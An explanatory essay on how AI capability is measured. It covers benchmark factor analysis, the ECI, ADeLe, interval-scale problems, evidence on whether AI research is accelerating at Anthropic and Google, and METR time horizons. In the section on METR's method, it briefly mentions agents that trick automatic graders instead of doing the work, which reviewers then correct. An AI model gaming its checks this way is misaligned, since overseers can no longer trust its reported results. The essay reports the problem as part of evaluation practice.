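Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in language models' test scores is largely a proxy for model size, which has no counterpart in people. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimise them for known benchmarks. Either could make models' scores correlate for reasons unrelated to why people's scores do.

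The ADeLe Team, which developed an alternative evaluation method, notes that factor analysis also misses abilities that nearly all models have or nearly all lack. If every model in a pool can read English perfectly, reading explains none of the differences between their scores, even though every test requires it.

Models can have only one to three abilities and still be "jagged", meaning very good at some things and poor at others, although the team also argues that these two claims are inconsistent. If all models are strong at recalling facts and weak at visual puzzles, one factor can describe the differences between models well, while every model looks jagged compared with a person.

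*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides some evidence that this happens. The researchers found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models and 11 people a game in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes needlessly. People mainly had trouble remembering their earlier moves, and with a record of those moves they scored about 0.98 out of 1. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. Adding a text description to the image raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. The models are now old, but the example shows how people and models can fail the same test for different reasons.

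### People and models on four axes

Because of these differences, a single scale can't fit both people and models. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, but a single scale has to rate the same benchmark as harder for everyone.

One version of the ECI that included people avoided this problem by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which presumably made the models look stronger relative to people. The position of "human level" on a single axis therefore depends heavily on which tests the index includes.

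The four-axis version of the ECI, from 2026, keeps the easy benchmarks and gives every test taker four abilities. The test takers include nine human tiers, ranging from the average person to committees of experts. The expected score is:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(weighted sum of the four abilities − difficulty)

The floor is the score that guessing would earn, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. Each benchmark has its own set of weights, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The fit produced these axes:

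| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
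| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, ARC (AI2) | Unknown, as the leading models haven't taken these tests |

The second row is less impressive than it looks. Every model since 2023 ranks above all the human tiers on that axis, mainly because the tests reward recall across a whole field. Even people with a relevant PhD scored only 43% on the WMDP chemistry questions.

Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one did. The gain was about 1,000, plus or minus 33, presumably in summed log-probabilities. Much of it may come from including people, whose results a single axis can't fit, so the gain doesn't show that models alone need four axes.

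The data are also very sparse. Test takers have scores on only 6% of the benchmarks, or about six each, and the four abilities are estimated from those scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The final version assumes that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last.

With these assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes, but four placed the human tiers differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The axes reasonably describe how the benchmarks differ, but the human comparisons are much less certain.

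### Ability profiles

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe, a method that defines abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. It has 18 dimensions, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, each with written descriptions of difficulty levels from 0 to 5. On the spatial reasoning scale, copying text is level 0, picturing the path of a thrown ball is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. A language model used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 benchmark questions on every dimension.

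A model's ability on a dimension is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Unlike an ECI score, this number doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison. But a failure can lower the score for the wrong ability. If a question is level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, a wrong answer lowers the mathematics score, even if the model failed because it lacked the scientific knowledge.

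Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. This is probably the 0.882 that the ADeLe Team gives for GPT-4o on new questions from familiar tasks. It means that, given one random question GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, the method has an 88.2% chance of rating success as more likely on the first. For unfamiliar tasks the figure is 0.851, which is still good, since guessing would give 0.5.

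A later analysis followed 21 models over time, combining the 18 dimensions into ten groups. Scores rose in all ten, mostly in straight lines, which one would also expect if a single ability were driving them. At least one model has passed level 5 in every group, but no question is rated above 5, so scores beyond that are extrapolations. The data include no Claude models or agentic tasks.

Profiles worked less well in the 2024 Concordia contest, in which agents negotiated, formed alliances and decided whether to join a strike. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, and differed only in their scaffolds. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to require, such as persuasion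 or coordination. They later used these labels to estimate each agent's abilities and predict its scores in held-out scenarios.

Elo ratings closely matched the agents' average scores. The researchers published an agent's profile only if it explained at least 35% of the variation in the held-back scores. For some agents, every method the researchers tried did worse than predicting the agent's average.

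Elo ratings from the first phase didn't reliably predict the final either. The agent rated highest in the first phase had the lowest rating of the six finalists in the final, and the agent rated fourth won. Only 24 points had separated the two in the first phase, and the finalists then faced new opponents, so a change of order isn't surprising.

### How much a single number loses

Zhu tested this directly by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11. For the four benchmarks closest to paid or agentic work, a plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with decision-tree methods. The other work-related benchmarks stayed among the predictors, so this was easier than predicting a new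 kind of task.

That is a strong result for something as simple as an average. A single number is also much easier to estimate when most models have only a few scores, as the trouble with the four-axis version shows. The detail it omits matters most when two models have similar overall scores but different strengths, as the leading models often do.

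## Whether equal steps mean equal progress

A number that reproduces most benchmark scores can rank models well but still be a poor guide to how fast they are improving. Saying that progress has doubled requires comparing a recent gain with an earlier one, such as a rise from 160 to 170 on the ECI with a rise from 130 to 140. The comparison is valid only if both 10-point rises represent the same amount of improvement, which requires an interval scale.

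An ordinal scale does support some claims about speed. If one company took a year to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another took six months, the second was faster over that stretch, however anyone numbers the levels. But the strongest models reach levels that no earlier model has reached, so there is no earlier time to compare with theirs. Claims that the frontier is accelerating therefore depend on the sizes of the intervals between levels.

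### The curve sets the distances

The ECI's method turns scores into distances with a link function, the S-shaped curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. The case against treating those distances as amounts of progress goes like this:

1. The link function determines how far apart the models are.
2. Other link functions fit the scores about as well.
3. The method assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape.
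4. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the S-curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% as 1 unit of ability each. The curve, not the scores themselves, makes a gain of 23 percentage points equal to a gain of 15.

Suppose the best models of five successive years score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark. The table shows each year's gain in ability under four link functions, with every column rescaled so that the gains add up to 4. The second curve is score = e^(−e^(−x)), where x is ability minus difficulty. It approaches 100% slowly, so each point gained near the top counts as a larger gain in ability. The third curve is its mirror image, and the fourth is a straight ramp.

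| Rise in score | S-curve | Slow near 100% | Slow near 0% | Straight ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 27% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 0.79 |
| 27% to 50% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

With the S-curve, the same models show perfectly steady progress. With the curve that is slow near 100%, their progress accelerates, and the last gain is 1.9 times the first. With that curve's mirror image, progress slows, and with the ramp, it speeds up and then slows.

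A second benchmark is of limited help in choosing between the curves. If the same five models scored 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% on a harder test, the S-curve would fit those scores almost exactly by making the new test 1 unit harder. But the accelerating curve could fit all ten scores to within 2 percentage points if the harder test had a slope about 20% lower. The ECI's typical error is about 10 points, so a handful of scores like these couldn't show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues' real data don't show this either, since a straight ramp fits them as well as the S-curve does.

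A different curve would probably not change the overall picture much, because each benchmark covers only part of the range and the curve mainly affects the spacing within that part. Replacing every model's ECI with its rank, which discards the intervals, produces a very similar chart, because the two correlate at about 0.97.

That is reassuring about the choice of curve, but it also makes a tidy line on the chart weak evidence that the intervals are right. Ranks are a bad measure of progress, because a company that splits one big upgrade into ten small releases raises the top rank by ten instead of one.

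### One shape for every benchmark

When models take overlapping benchmarks, the ECI's method can distinguish a large improvement in the models from a benchmark on which scores rise easily. This depends on the assumption that benchmarks differ only in difficulty and slope.

On real benchmarks, guessing puts a floor under multiple-choice scores, and faulty questions put a ceiling on scores. If a test is made of very easy and very hard questions, scores plateau in the middle. Epoch AI corrected for floors and ceilings when it built a separate index from WeirdML V2, a version of the machine-learning benchmark (Epoch AI, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026).

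If each benchmark may have any curve that rises with ability, the scores can establish only the order of the models, not the distances between them. For example, suppose three models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3. If we move the strongest to 5 and stretch every benchmark's curve so that it gives at 5 the score it used to give at 3, all the predicted scores stay the same. No result could then show whether the strongest model belongs at 3 or at 5. Mokken scaling and other statistical methods for this kind of data don't estimate distances.

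The logic is sound, but the problem is less severe in practice than the conclusion suggests. Nobody thinks benchmark curves can have just any shape, and mild differences in shape should cause mild distortions. The ECI can probably support a rough claim, such as that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between two neighbouring releases. A claim that progress is 1.9 times as fast is much more sensitive to these distortions.

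Rasch's model, which assumes that every task has the same discrimination, partly solves this problem. Under that assumption, a gain of 1 unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task, so the unit has a fixed meaning. Researchers could try to assemble a set of tasks that meets this condition, but the result would be an interval scale only for passing tests, not for skill at the work.

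Elo ratings have the same limit. A model that wins 99.9% of its coding contests against another has odds of 999 to 1 and a lead of about 1,200 points, but it isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming. Even in chess, where skill and winning are nearly the same thing, the two are harder to equate at the highest level. The best engines essentially never lose to people, largely because they don't make clear mistakes. Games between engines from the normal starting position would mostly be draws, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions that neither engine would have allowed. It is debatable whether a lead in those games reflects the same quality that separates a grandmaster from a club player.

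Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in exactly the same proportion, so a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer marked at the same fixed points disagree in between. Physicists eventually solved this with better theory and many comparisons between instruments. AI researchers might do the same, but they have no fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water to start from.

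### When the tests change with the models

A change in the tests can make it look as if models are improving faster than before. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models they expect to test, and they drop benchmarks that no longer do, so the tests change along with the models.

Suppose models have two skills, reasoning and recall, and gain 1 unit a year in each. Then developers shift their effort, and models start gaining 1.5 units a year in reasoning and 0.5 in recall. An index with equal shares of reasoning and recall tests would still rise by 1 unit a year. But if all the new benchmarks test reasoning, the index could rise by up to 1.5 units a year, making progress seem up to 50% faster.

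Something like this may have happened around 2024. The first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, appeared that year. So did many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step problems, the tasks that such working helps most. In Epoch's data, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. Without the fit's penalty on extreme values, the ratio is about 2.

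We would expect this if the new tests matched the new models' strengths, because the fit would then overestimate both the models' ability and the benchmarks' discrimination. But the questions in newer benchmarks may also be more uniform in difficulty, which could explain the figures without an artefact.

An index that handled the benchmarks' curves badly could also make real acceleration look like a steady rise, if new benchmarks covered ever wider ranges of difficulty over the same period.

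Schools have dealt with this problem for decades. An examiner who wants to follow children's reading from age 8 to age 14 can't give them all the same test, because it would be too hard for the youngest or too easy for the oldest. The usual solution, known as vertical scaling, is to write a test for each age, include some questions from the neighbouring ages' tests, and use those shared questions to join the tests into one scale. Depending on the method used to join them, children's progress can appear to slow with age and the gaps between them to narrow, or the upper end of the scale can stretch so that both appear to grow. The test results alone offer little basis for choosing between the methods.

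This problem is easier for examiners, who may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of children. The ECI covers roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the possible scores are missing.

### Did progress speed up around 2024?

Epoch treats the ECI as roughly linear in capability, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. If so, a bend in the trend reflects a real change in the pace of progress. The best support for this view is that straight lines fitted to past scores have predicted later ones well.

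Epoch AI tested for a bend in April 2026, using four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, at a 50% chance of success
- an index built from several maths benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of trend, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each trend to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than comparing how well the trends fit past data, because a flexible curve can fit the noise in that data and then forecast badly.

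To keep release dates from distorting the results, they also analyzed four versions of the data. One included only models that had set a new record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, one by drawing straight lines between record-setting models, so that a company couldn't create apparent progress by releasing more often. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

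The ECI, the time horizon and the maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted them best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

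These results are harder to dismiss than a bend in one chart. A smooth change of scale can turn a steady rise into a gradual acceleration, but it can't create a sudden break at a particular date. The scale could create such a break only if it changed abruptly at the level models had reached by then.

New benchmarks could cause such a change, though. In the maths index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its discrimination is 30–40% lower than that of the other benchmarks. METR's time horizon combines a set of short, easy tasks with sets of longer ones, so it may have a similar break where the sets meet. The three measures that agree are also less independent than they look, because FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the maths index.

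WeirdML V2 is the only one of the four measures built from a single benchmark, so its scores don't depend on how different tests are joined. Its straight line counts against the view that everything accelerated. Epoch AI explains the line differently, saying that developers haven't concentrated on training models for the benchmark's conditions, which are five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend.

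Both explanations fit the evidence. Models probably did start improving faster at maths and programming, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Epoch itself warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence, because it depends on whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress.

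Whether progress counts as accelerating also depends on the choice of scale. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon because its trend over time is roughly a straight line on that scale. A horizon that doubles every six months therefore counts as steady progress in this study, although the same data curve steeply upwards when plotted in hours.

### Anthropic's factor of two

In 2026 the question began to matter in practice. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall capabilities must be progressing, or about to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research. Because the first condition compares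 rates of progress, it can't be tested with an ordinal scale.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Reasonable changes to the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

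METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states the claim more broadly still, reporting that the company is "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That sentence doesn't mention an index or well-specified tasks.

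A confidence interval for a ratio of slopes accounts for noise in the scores, but not for the possibility that a point near the top of the AECI represents a different amount of progress from a point lower down. In the worked example above, changing the link function alone turned steady gains into gains that differed 1.9-fold between the first year and the last. The AECI draws on more than one benchmark, so the effect on it should be smaller, but there is no good public estimate of how much smaller.

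The result also depends on which models go into the calculation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the 1.9 reflects scores catching up with the models' actual ability rather than the models improving. EconoTimes adds that METR named overfitting to benchmarks and Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth as possible reasons for a high estimate.

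Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the results of the public models alone. Adding recent internal models, which outsiders can't test, makes that explanation hard to sustain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed. METR also judged that other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.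 The AECI figure is the part of the case that the public can see, so METR's conclusion may be better supported than that figure suggests.

Small differences in the ratio greatly change what people infer from it. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, uses it to estimate how much AI speeds up human researchers. In this model, progress comes from growth in training compute and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the rate of progress (a ratio of 2) requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise ninefold, the square of three. With a ratio of 1.4, algorithms have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which requires about three times the labour.

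In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report. No existing capability index can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Given the uncertainty in the scale, the index alone could not justify a much stronger conclusion.

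### Google's steady line

Google DeepMind reached a different result with its own index. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

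Two private indices can't establish that Anthropic is accelerating and Google isn't, although that may be true. One index could show a steady line and the other a bend because they use different benchmarks or join old tests to new ones differently. Running both companies' models through both indices would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurement.

A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule. More frequent releases needn't mean faster progress, as the example of the ten small upgrades shows. AI could also be contributing a lot even if the line stays straight, because improvements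 may get harder to find and a lab may need the extra help just to keep its old pace.

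## Human working time as the unit

A point on the ECI or on an Elo leaderboard has no meaning outside its own scale. METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, meaning METR would have expected it to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

METR's method is close to Rasch's model, which also places agents and tasks on one scale. But Rasch's model estimates a task's difficulty from the test takers' results, while METR sets it beforehand by timing people on the task.

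### From timing people to a horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

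METR then connects a model to a scaffold and runs the agent six times on every task, with limits on time and tokens. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the program instead of doing the work, and correct those marks.

Finally, a computer fits a curve to each agent's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(task length in minutes)

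The number a reflects the agent's ability, and b determines how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when that chance is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

The AI researcher Jacob Hilton re-ran METR's code for *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* and got a = 4.13 and b = 0.70 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These values give a 50% horizon of 2^(4.13/0.70), or about 60 minutes. Each doubling of the task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.70, which almost exactly halves the odds. The model therefore had a 67% chance of completing a half-hour task (odds of 2 to 1) and a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task (odds of 1 to 2). Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, where the odds reach 4 to 1.

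METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. On this curve it would be about 36 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

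Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result 83% of the time. If each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, the figure would be about 60%. So a second try at a failed task is less likely to succeed than the horizon alone suggests.

### Why success falls along this curve

METR chose its curve because it fits the data, but two simple models try to explain the shape. The philosopher Toby Ord treats a long task as a chain of short steps, all equally hard, and the agent has to get every one right. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through an hour's worth of steps has a 25% chance of getting through two hours' worth. Ord calls this a constant hazard rate, and the formula is:

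chance of success = 0.5^(task length / horizon)

Hilton starts from a different idea, that a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard step. Imagine drawing a random number for each minute of the task to represent the difficulty of its steps, and then a separate batch of random numbers for the agent, with more numbers for a stronger agent. The agent succeeds if the highest number of all is in its batch. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so an agent with 60 numbers has a 60 in 180 chance on a task with 120. In general:

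chance of success = horizon / (horizon + task length)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the task as the opponent and its length as the opponent's strength. In this model, doubling an agent's horizon adds 120 Elo points, and multiplying it by ten adds 400.

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the two models predict the following:

| Task length | Ord's model | Hilton's model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
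| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

Their predictions are close for tasks up to the horizon and far apart for much longer ones. Hilton's model also predicts a b of about 0.69 for every agent. In METR's early data, b ranged from 0.49 to 0.78 across 14 AI models and was usually below 0.69. Hilton points out that errors in the human times would flatten the curve and lower b, so these values are reasonable support for Hilton's model.

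Ord's model doesn't allow for agents that notice their mistakes and fix them, and Hilton's leaves out failures on the easier steps. In reply to Hilton, Ord called the constant hazard rate a first approximation and suggested modelling a task as a chain of steps that vary in difficulty. Hilton thinks that a combined model would be better in principle but that the data are too noisy to fit one.

Hilton's table of fitted curves also includes people, whose 50% horizon works out at about 93 minutes because they often failed the longer tasks. Their b was only 0.39, so their chances of success fell more slowly with task length than any model's. An agent with a 12-hour horizon therefore isn't eight times as good as the people METR timed, even though its horizon is about eight times as long.

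### From one hour to 27

METR introduced the measure in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who combined two existing task sets, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new, shorter tasks. METR then estimated that horizons were doubling every seven months. Those results are now out of date. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

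Even the larger suite soon became too easy. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, at 719 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

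In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on new and harder tasks. They found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

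Doubling every seven months is about 3.3-fold growth in a year, and doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, had already estimated tenfold annual growth and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

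No program can mark such work as simply a success or a failure, so it doesn't fit easily into a time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to stay hard to establish. The 27-hour figure is therefore good evidence about long technical tasks with a clear right answer, but much weaker evidence about a researcher's week, which also includes deciding what to work on.

### A flat stretch in the scale

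METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, the latest of which was Claude Mythos from spring 2026. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve that was fitted to the data and could not go down. All the models shared the same curve.

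The simpler of the two fitted versions changes only the line. The fuller one is an IRT model that also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, based on its length, its family of similar tasks and a random deviation. It also accounts for the fact that repeated attempts tend to have the same result.

The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a task that takes a person half an hour was barely harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

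To check that the bend wasn't just noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, rotating through all five. Both new versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of error, but the gains came mainly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models the improvement was too uncertain to establish, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincided. The finding therefore changes estimates for models from the GPT-4 era more than estimates for current ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

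Their straight-line comparison was itself an improvement on METR's usual method, which gives each agent its own b and can produce odd results. If Claude Opus 4.6 had passed all the short tasks it failed, its horizon would have come out about 25% shorter, because without those failures the fitted curve would be steeper and would drop to 50% at a shorter task length. Giving all agents the same b largely prevents this, and that version beat METR's usual one on 11 of the 12 measures.

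Nguyen and Fithian also offer a checklist for anyone who wants to express AI ability in an outside unit, such as human time:

- Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
- Are one ability per agent and one difficulty per task enough to predict the results?
- Does the outside unit mean the same thing for every task, and can people measure it well?
- Does it predict which tasks AI finds hard?
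- Does an equal step in the unit mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's suite, but poorly for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal increases in time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty in that range. They add that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding, and that later researchers found the same for a broad range of paid tasks. Human time may therefore not work as a unit outside software.

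Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model gives each AI an ability score, like a Rasch ability, and then converts it into a time. When they skipped the conversion and simply scaled and shifted the ability scores to fit METR's chart, the match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996). Oddly, it was closer than the match for their own time horizons. The flat stretch affects the conversion into minutes, but it hardly changes an ability score, which depends on results across the whole suite.

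METR's chart can thus be read as a chart of model ability with its axis labeled in minutes. The pass rate shows much the same trend, since each rise of about 6 percentage points on METR's suite has corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The minutes help readers picture the tasks, but they are less exact than the ranking of the models.

### Twice the hours, twice the ability?

The time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. If it does, a steep curve in hours could reflect steady rather than exponential improvement in AI capability.

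A good solver might finish an easy crossword in 5 minutes and a hard one in 30, while a beginner might need 20 minutes and two hours, four times as long in both cases. Psychologists who study test-taking similarly find that differences in ability and difficulty multiply the time a person takes rather than add a fixed number of minutes.

Suppose each unit of difficulty doubles the time a person needs. A task of difficulty 5 takes 32 minutes, one of difficulty 6 takes 64 minutes and one of difficulty 10 takes about 17 hours. If an AI gains one unit of ability every 3.6 months, its horizon doubles every 3.6 months, even though its ability is rising in a straight line.

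The two versions of Claude Opus show why the choice of scale matters. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a gain of 426 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that gain would exceed all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5. Few people would say that about two models released less than three months apart. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8.2 for the rise from one minute to 293 minutes, which makes Opus 4.6 a large but believable advance.

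These numbers are uncertain. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 was really 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the step was only 25 minutes. But the problem doesn't depend on this pair, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows as much in the latest 3.6 months as in all the time before.

One could accept that conclusion and argue that time is the right measure because employers pay for work by the hour. An agent that can take on two-day jobs might be worth twice as much as one limited to one-day jobs. This is a claim about economic value, and it needs evidence from paid work. The logarithm may not be the right measure of ability either, since its only advantage is that it avoids the strangest comparisons.

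Epoch tested for a bend in the trend and found that progress also speeds up on the logarithmic scale. Part of that may come from combining METR's short and long tasks. The shortest quarter of METR's earlier suite mostly tests single actions, while most of the rest need many steps, which can turn small differences between agents into large ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps in a row 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time does so 13% of the time.

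### Errors in the human times

The human times are estimates too, but METR's method treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), re-ran the analysis with uncertain times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the times were wrong by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

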